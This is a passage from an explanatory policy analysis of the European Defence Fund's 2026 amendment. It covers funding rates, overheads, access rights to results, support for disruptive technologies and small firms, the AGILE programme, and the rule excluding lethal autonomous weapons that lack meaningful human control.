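The change helps consortia that did not qualify for these bonuses. On a €10 million test campaign, they can now receive €10 million instead of €8 million. But the bonuses no longer encourage consortia to bring small firms into testing, because the Fund cannot pay more than 100 % of costs. Only the award criterion on cross-border cooperation can still do that, in calls that include it.

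Higher funding rates save governments and companies money on each project, but the Fund's budget does not grow with the rates, so it can support fewer projects unless it cuts something else. For example, €100 million supports €125 million of testing at a rate of 80 %, but only €100 million at 100 %.

### From what date the new rates apply

The Council of the European Union's compromise text applies the new rates from 1 January 2025, nearly two years before the amendment entered into force. The preamble in the Official Journal, which Europalov reproduces, justifies an earlier start only for the costs of testing in Ukraine, so the legislators may have dropped the earlier date for the rates.

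The earlier date for the rates has probably survived. The preamble of June 2026 also mentioned only testing in Ukraine, but the article on start dates in the same document covered both changes. The articles of an EU regulation are binding, while the preamble explains them. A consortium should still confirm the date in the final article of the published regulation before counting on the money.

The compromise text also does not specify whether 1 January 2025 refers to the call, the grant agreement or the costs. A consortium that signed its grant in 2024 and planned tests for 2026 could claim the new rate only if the date refers to costs. Otherwise, the old ceiling of 80 %, plus any bonuses, would apply.

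### Overheads and lump sums

Eligible costs include overheads such as rent, administration and site security. Under Article 15, a recipient can claim these as a flat 25 % of its direct costs, excluding subcontracting, support to third parties and any unit costs or lump sums that already include overheads. For example, a company with €4 million of its own direct costs and €1 million of subcontracting can add €1 million for overheads, bringing its eligible costs to €6 million. At a funding rate of 50 %, it receives up to €3 million.

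A company with higher overheads can claim the actual amount instead of the flat rate. It must follow its usual accounting practices and tell the Commission about them, and national authorities must accept those practices for similar defence work. This may suit a company with expensive secure buildings. The flat rate is simpler for a small firm that has never had a defence contract.

If the Fund covers less than half of a project's total costs, Article 16 allows the Commission to pay without reimbursing individual costs. It can pay when the project reaches agreed milestones or meets performance indicators, or it can set a single lump sum, including overheads, based on a provisional budget that the co-financing governments have already approved.

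The higher SME bonus can make a consortium ineligible for this option. If the €50 million prototype were the whole action and had no ineligible costs, the consortium would qualify at the old rate of 47 % but not at the new rate of 50 %. The amendment raises the bonus without changing the threshold in Article 16, so some consortia will get more money but lose the option of simpler accounting.

### What co-financing governments may see

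For research actions, the 2021 regulation gives all member states and associated countries free access to a "special report" on the results, which their armed forces and security services may use. If two or more states jointly hire the funding recipients to develop the results further, those states also get free access to the results they need for that contract. Development actions had no comparable rule, even for governments that helped to pay for them.

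This led to a dispute over the 2026 amendment. According to Eunews (2026), member states argued that they were responsible for controlling the use of military technology they had helped finance, while companies insisted on control over their products and intellectual property.

The companies won the more important points. The Commission's draft would have granted governments access on fair and reasonable conditions. The agreed article in the Council of the European Union's text instead requires recipients and co-financing authorities to negotiate, with the aim of granting it on those conditions. The article does not specify what happens if they fail to agree.

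Governments may use this access only to assess the results and their possible use in defence planning. They do not gain ownership of patents or know-how, and they must use the results for non-commercial and non-competitive purposes. They can see technology that a company owned before the project only if they strictly need it to understand the results and the owner consents. If Italy helped to pay for a radar, for example, its engineers could study the test data to decide whether the radar suited an Italian frigate, but they could not pass the design to a rival manufacturer to get a cheaper version.

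A co-financing government can still negotiate for more rights to a project's results. Under the published preamble, as reproduced by Europalov, companies may agree to let the government use the results for certification, testing or integration into its own systems. The government's best chance to obtain such rights is before it commits its money, because the regulation guarantees it little afterwards.

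It is doubtful that the new right will speed up grants. In its draft, the Commission predicted that the right would "reduce time to grant", but the negotiators removed those words. According to the final preamble, negotiations should become easier, but the agreed article gives the parties another subject to negotiate.

### Have the bonuses changed who takes part?

SMEs received about 20 % of the Fund's money in the first three rounds. A project qualifies for the SME bonus if at least 10 % of its costs go to SMEs, so some consortia may have earned the bonus without changing their plans. But the 20 % is an average across research and development, and the SME share of a single prototype project could still be well below 10 %.

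The best available figures on PESCO come from the EDIDP, the Fund's forerunner for development. EU Reporter found that 15 of the 26 projects selected in the EDIDP's 2020 calls had PESCO status. The 10 extra percentage points may have encouraged governments to bring projects into PESCO, but it is just as plausible that PESCO projects did well because their governments had already agreed on what to build.

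SMEs made up 35 % of the entities in those calls and received 30 % of the funding. In the Fund, they make up a larger share of participants, 43 %, but receive a smaller share of the money. This does not show that the bonuses failed, because the Fund also pays for research, where the bonuses do not apply, and its calls cover a different mix of projects.

The new rates also cannot explain much of the recent rise in applications. Applicants submitted the record number of proposals for 2026 before the amendment became law. Some may have known about the agreement reached that spring, but The Brussels Times reported that the number of proposals had already risen by 38% the year before.

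The effect of the bonuses is even harder to isolate because the award criteria used to give double weight to new cross-border cooperation, which gave a large company a second reason to recruit an Estonian SME. Project budgets would be a better test. If the bonuses influence how consortia divide the work, many development activities should have SME shares just above 10 % and mid-cap shares just above 15 %, with few just below. The Commission needs those shares to calculate the bonuses, so it should be able to check.

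## Disruptive technologies and the exclusion of certain autonomous weapons

Most of the Fund's rules suit large consortia that develop equipment governments already want, rather than small firms with unproven ideas. The regulation therefore reserves some money and sets easier rules for "disruptive technologies for defence". All projects, including disruptive ones, must comply with Article 10(6), which bars support for weapons that international law prohibits and for certain autonomous weapons.

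### What counts as disruptive

Article 2 defines a disruptive technology as an enhanced or completely new technology that radically changes defence. This change could be "a paradigm shift in the concept and conduct of defence affairs", for instance because existing technologies become obsolete.

The definition of disruptive technology does not list any fields, so artificial intelligence (AI) does not qualify automatically. AI software that helps a radar operator sort signals slightly faster is an ordinary improvement, but software that let cheap drones find submarines reliably could qualify, because submarines depend on staying hidden.

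Nobody can be sure in advance that a technology will be disruptive. Article 6 allows for this by covering projects "conducive to developing" disruptive technologies, so applicants need to show only that their project could lead to one. The Commission also has considerable influence over what counts as disruptive, because it decides which calls to label that way.

### How much money the Fund reserves

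Article 4 reserves 4 to 8 % of the Fund's budget for disruptive technologies. That is €378 million to €756 million of the legal total of €9.453 billion, or an average of €54 million to €108 million a year. It would be about €291 million to €583 million of the €7.3 billion total that the Commission now uses. The law still refers to the larger total, so the Commission should have to allocate at least €378 million, about 5.2 % of the money available.

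The Commission can meet the rule by allocating money to calls and awards, even if every project fails. This is reasonable for risky research, but meeting the rule does not show that the Fund has produced anything disruptive.

The 2026 calls included three "non-thematic" ones, in which applicants choose their own subject. b2match, a platform for business networking events, lists one for disruptive technologies, one for development projects by SMEs, and one for research by SMEs and research organisations. The research call had a budget of €35 million and closed on 29 September, according to Welcomeurope's *European Defence Fund (EDF)*. Suggested topics included adapting civilian technology for defence and countering hybrid warfare, which combines military force with means such as cyberattacks and sabotage.

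It is unclear whether the research call counts towards the 4 to 8 %. The reference number on Welcomeurope includes "DIS", the code for disruptive technologies, but the one on b2match does not. If the call counts, it alone supplies about two thirds of the minimum yearly average.

These sums are small compared with the Fund's spending on major equipment. The Brussels Times reports that half of the €1.006 billion available in 2026 is for major defence capabilities, including projects that turn earlier research into prototypes.

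The Fund also supports newcomers through the EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), which it has run since 2022. EUDIS includes research calls, business coaching, hackathons and equity financing, and takes about 20 % of the money committed each year. Another initiative, BraveTech EU, lets Ukrainian and EU firms work together on needs that Ukraine has identified, with funding that grows in stages as they test and improve their designs. The Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the agreed text of a separate programme, AGILE, describes both initiatives.

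### Applying without partners

The usual requirement of three entities from three countries does not apply to disruptive technologies. Under Article 10(5), a single company or university could receive a grant.

In practice, the Fund's research and development grants still seem to go to consortia. The preamble to AGILE describes the EUDIS grants as "for consortia", and the only support it mentions for single firms is services such as coaching and matchmaking. It justifies AGILE partly by the need to support individual SMEs directly, an argument that would be weak if they could easily get grants from the Fund on their own. A company without partners should check the conditions of the call before it starts writing a proposal.

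Disruptive projects are also free from the fixed fields in Article 24. Topics for other projects must concern one of the following:

- preparing, protecting, deploying and sustaining forces
- information, command, surveillance and cyber defence
- "engagement and effectors", which covers weapons and other means of acting on a target

Few military technologies fall outside all three, so this freedom probably matters less than the one on partners.

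In a development project, a disruptive prototype still has the same basic funding rate of 20 % as any other, and at least two governments must intend to buy or use the result. A start-up with a radically new sensor could therefore apply alone but fail because no army has yet identified a need for it.

### Shorter applications, and the extension to small firms

Since December 2025, Article 6 has let the work programme set the forms of funding, the selection and award criteria, and the procedures for disruptive technologies. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains that such projects may be particularly small or need support quickly.

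The Commission amended its 2026 work programme to halve the length of applications for disruptive technologies and reduce the number of award criteria, according to The Brussels Times' *EU amends defence funding processes, sets stage for Ukraine's involvement*. This saves work for the many unsuccessful applicants and for the evaluators, who are in short supply.

Shorter applications do less to reduce the wait between getting a result and signing a grant. In the 2023 round, consortia waited 176 days for a result and another 213 days to sign. Fully funded research projects do not have to arrange co-financing, but the Commission must still check who owns the participants, and the states concerned must agree on how to protect any classified information.

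The 2026 amendment extends Article 6 to "R&D actions carried out by SMEs". The extension is narrower than the article's new title suggests, because the agreed text published by the Council of the European Union leaves the Fund's other rules on disruptive technologies unchanged.

| Rule | Disruptive technologies | Other projects by SMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Work programme can set special procedures and criteria | Yes, since December 2025 | Yes, since November 2026 |
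| Reserved share of the budget | 4 to 8 % | None |
| Three entities from three countries | Not required by law | Required, except for feasibility studies |
| Fixed capability fields | Do not apply | Apply |

An SME with an ordinary but useful product may therefore get a shorter form, but it still needs partners in two other countries. The amendment also no longer requires each work programme to state the overall budget benefiting SMEs' cross-border participation, which will make it harder to see how much money is meant for SMEs.

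The article does not specify whether every participant must be an SME. This matters for projects like those in the 2026 research call, where small firms can work with universities. The preamble reproduced by Europalov refers more loosely to "SME-related calls", which suggests the Commission has some discretion to include other partners. In practice, the Commission can use the new power only in the 2027 calls.

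For ordinary calls, the amendment also moves "potential of disruption" from the excellence criterion, which the 2021 rules applied to every proposal, to the innovation criterion, which the Commission can leave out. If it does, a radical proposal may have to compete with safer ones on excellence and quality of execution, without credit for its disruptive potential.

### AGILE, a faster programme outside the Fund

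The EU has created a separate programme for small firms, the Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE). It runs only during 2027 and has a budget of €115 million, according to the Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026). That is about 11 % of what the Fund offered in its 2026 calls.

Parliament approved AGILE on 6 October 2026 by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield*, 2026). The Council adopted it six days later. The first call should open in early 2027, according to Şeker's report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, *AB, savunma inovasyonunu 115 milyon avroluk programla destekleyecek* (2026).

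AGILE is for products that are close to use. Its definition of a disruptive product resembles the Fund's, but adds that the product must be ready to exploit by the end of the project. The aim is for armed forces to have the product within one to three years. An SME can apply alone and receive up to 100 % of its eligible costs, including some incurred in the three months before the call closes.

To save time, evaluators first read a short summary of each proposal. The Commission can then sign a grant after a preliminary check, relying on the applicant's own declarations about matters such as foreign control. It must complete the full evaluation within four months of the application deadline and cannot pay before then. In the Fund's 2023 round, it took almost 13 months from the deadline to sign a grant.

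AGILE also has no guarantee procedure for foreign-controlled firms. The hypothetical American-owned sensor maker in Jena could take part in the Fund with Germany's approval but could not apply to AGILE. In the preamble, the legislators call the burden and delay of guarantees "incompatible with the speed and flexibility" that the programme needs. They also expect removing the exception to exclude few firms, which suggests that not many rely on it.

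The programme's rules are more favourable to European-owned firms abroad. A Californian start-up owned by a Danish company could win support on condition that it moves to the EU or an associated country. AGILE could help pay for the move, but the Commission would release the money only after the firm met the conditions.

The Commission must later assess whether future EU programmes should use the same accelerated procedures. One year and €115 million may be enough to show whether the Commission can award grants faster, but it will take longer to find out whether armies use the products.

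### Weapons that international law prohibits

The first part of Article 10(6) excludes projects to develop anything whose use, development or production is prohibited by applicable international law. Any one of the three prohibitions is enough, so a consortium could not, for example, get funding to develop a chemical weapon by promising never to use it.

The word "applicable" is hard to interpret when EU countries have different treaty obligations. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, while Germany and most other members remain bound by it. A mine project with a German partner would clearly be ineligible. Eligibility is less clear for a consortium whose members all come from countries that have withdrawn, because the regulation does not specify whose obligations count.

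### Which autonomous weapons the Fund excludes

The second part denies funding to projects that develop lethal autonomous weapons if these would strike humans "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions", meaning decisions to choose a target and to attack it. This applies even if no treaty bans such weapons.

A project is therefore ineligible only if it develops a lethal autonomous weapon that strikes humans without the possibility of meaningful human control. The table applies these conditions to some hypothetical systems.

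| System | Excluded? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that finds and kills soldiers, with no way for an operator to intervene | Yes | It meets every condition |
| The same drone, but an operator studies and approves each target | No | A person keeps control |
| The same drone, with a setting that turns approval off | Unclear | Control is possible, but the user can remove it |
| A missile that finds and destroys an unattended radar by itself | No | The target is an object |
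| A missile that finds and destroys a crewed tank by itself | Unclear | The target is a vehicle with people inside |
| A self-driving supply truck | No | It is not a weapon |

It is unclear whether a drone that lets its operator turn human approval of strikes on or off is eligible, mainly because of the word "possibility". Under a literal reading, the rule excludes only weapons that nobody could control, so optional approval might be enough to make the drone eligible. But control must be possible "when carrying out strikes", and it is not possible when approval is turned off. This second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since otherwise adding an approval button could make almost any weapon eligible.

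The regulation does not define "meaningful human control". If a system shows an operator 40 targets and allows two seconds to approve each one, the operator formally makes every decision but has no time to notice that one target is a farmer. A reasonable test would consider what the operator knows, how long they have and whether they can stop an attack, but the Commission and its experts have to devise that test themselves.

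The rule probably covers research as well as "development actions". The ban on internationally prohibited weapons uses the same phrase, "actions for the development of", and the legislators are very unlikely to have meant to allow research projects on chemical weapons. The rule is harder to apply to research with many uses. An algorithm that recognises people in drone footage can help a rescue team or guide a weapon, and a project that develops only the algorithm is not obviously developing a weapon.

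Article 10(6) still allows funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". Many of these would be eligible anyway, because a warning sensor is not a weapon and a missile interceptor targets objects rather than people. The exception therefore matters most for defensive systems that might kill people, such as one that automatically returns fire at an enemy gun crew. The regulation does not specify whether such a system would count as a countermeasure, and a broad reading of the term would weaken the exclusion considerably.

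### How the ethics check works

Article 7 provides for a separate ethics check before the Commission signs a grant. The consortium first assesses the ethical issues in its own proposal. The Commission then screens the proposal using this self-assessment, with help from independent experts, including specialists in defence ethics. If the Commission finds serious issues, it can order a full ethics assessment.

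A proposal that is not ethically acceptable must be rejected. If the work is sensitive but acceptable, the funding agreement must set conditions for it. Participants must also obtain any required approvals from ethics committees or data protection authorities before the relevant work begins. For example, a consortium testing a body-worn sensor on soldiers might need approval to run the trial and to use the soldiers' medical data.

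Only six of the 142 proposals screened in the first three rounds went to a full assessment. This could mean that applicants avoid unacceptable ideas, or that the screening misses problems. The figure is also weak evidence about autonomous weapons in particular, because it covers every kind of ethical issue, including ordinary ones such as privacy.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference, because the experts are anonymous and proposals can contain classified information. But the regulation requires the ethics procedures to be "as transparent as possible", and the Commission could publish anonymised summaries of the six cases without revealing military secrets.

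### Is the exclusion strong enough?

The exclusion is narrow. It leaves eligible a weapon that chooses and attacks unattended equipment without any human decision, even though such a weapon could mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. Compliance is also hard to verify, because an eligible drone and an ineligible one may differ by a few lines of software, which engineers can change after the Commission has approved the project.

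There is a good reason not to exclude all autonomous weapons. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so requiring a person to approve every shot could leave it defenceless. A broader exclusion could still cover attacks on crewed vehicles but exempt missile defence.

Governments that oppose autonomous weapons can also vote against an award for a project that Article 10(6) allows, but they vote before the final design exists.

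The legislators have kept the wording of the exclusion while the programmes around it have become faster. The 2026 amendment does not change Article 10(6), and paragraph 20a of the preamble to AGILE repeats its rule on autonomous weapons almost word for word. The paragraph's number indicates that negotiators added it to the Commission's draft. They also wrote that the check should not cause delays or place an "undue administrative burden" on applicants.

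That will be difficult for the products AGILE is mainly meant to support. The same preamble praises cheap, software-based systems, including autonomous drones, that developers can update quickly. A single check at the start suits a missile with a fixed design better than a drone whose targeting software changes every month. For such systems, the Commission could require consortia to report any update that reduces the operator's control, and make payments conditional on that reporting.

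Even this would work only while the project lasts, because Article 10(6) restricts only what the Fund pays for. A government could buy a drone that the Fund helped to develop, then pay the manufacturer from its own budget to remove the need for an operator's approval.
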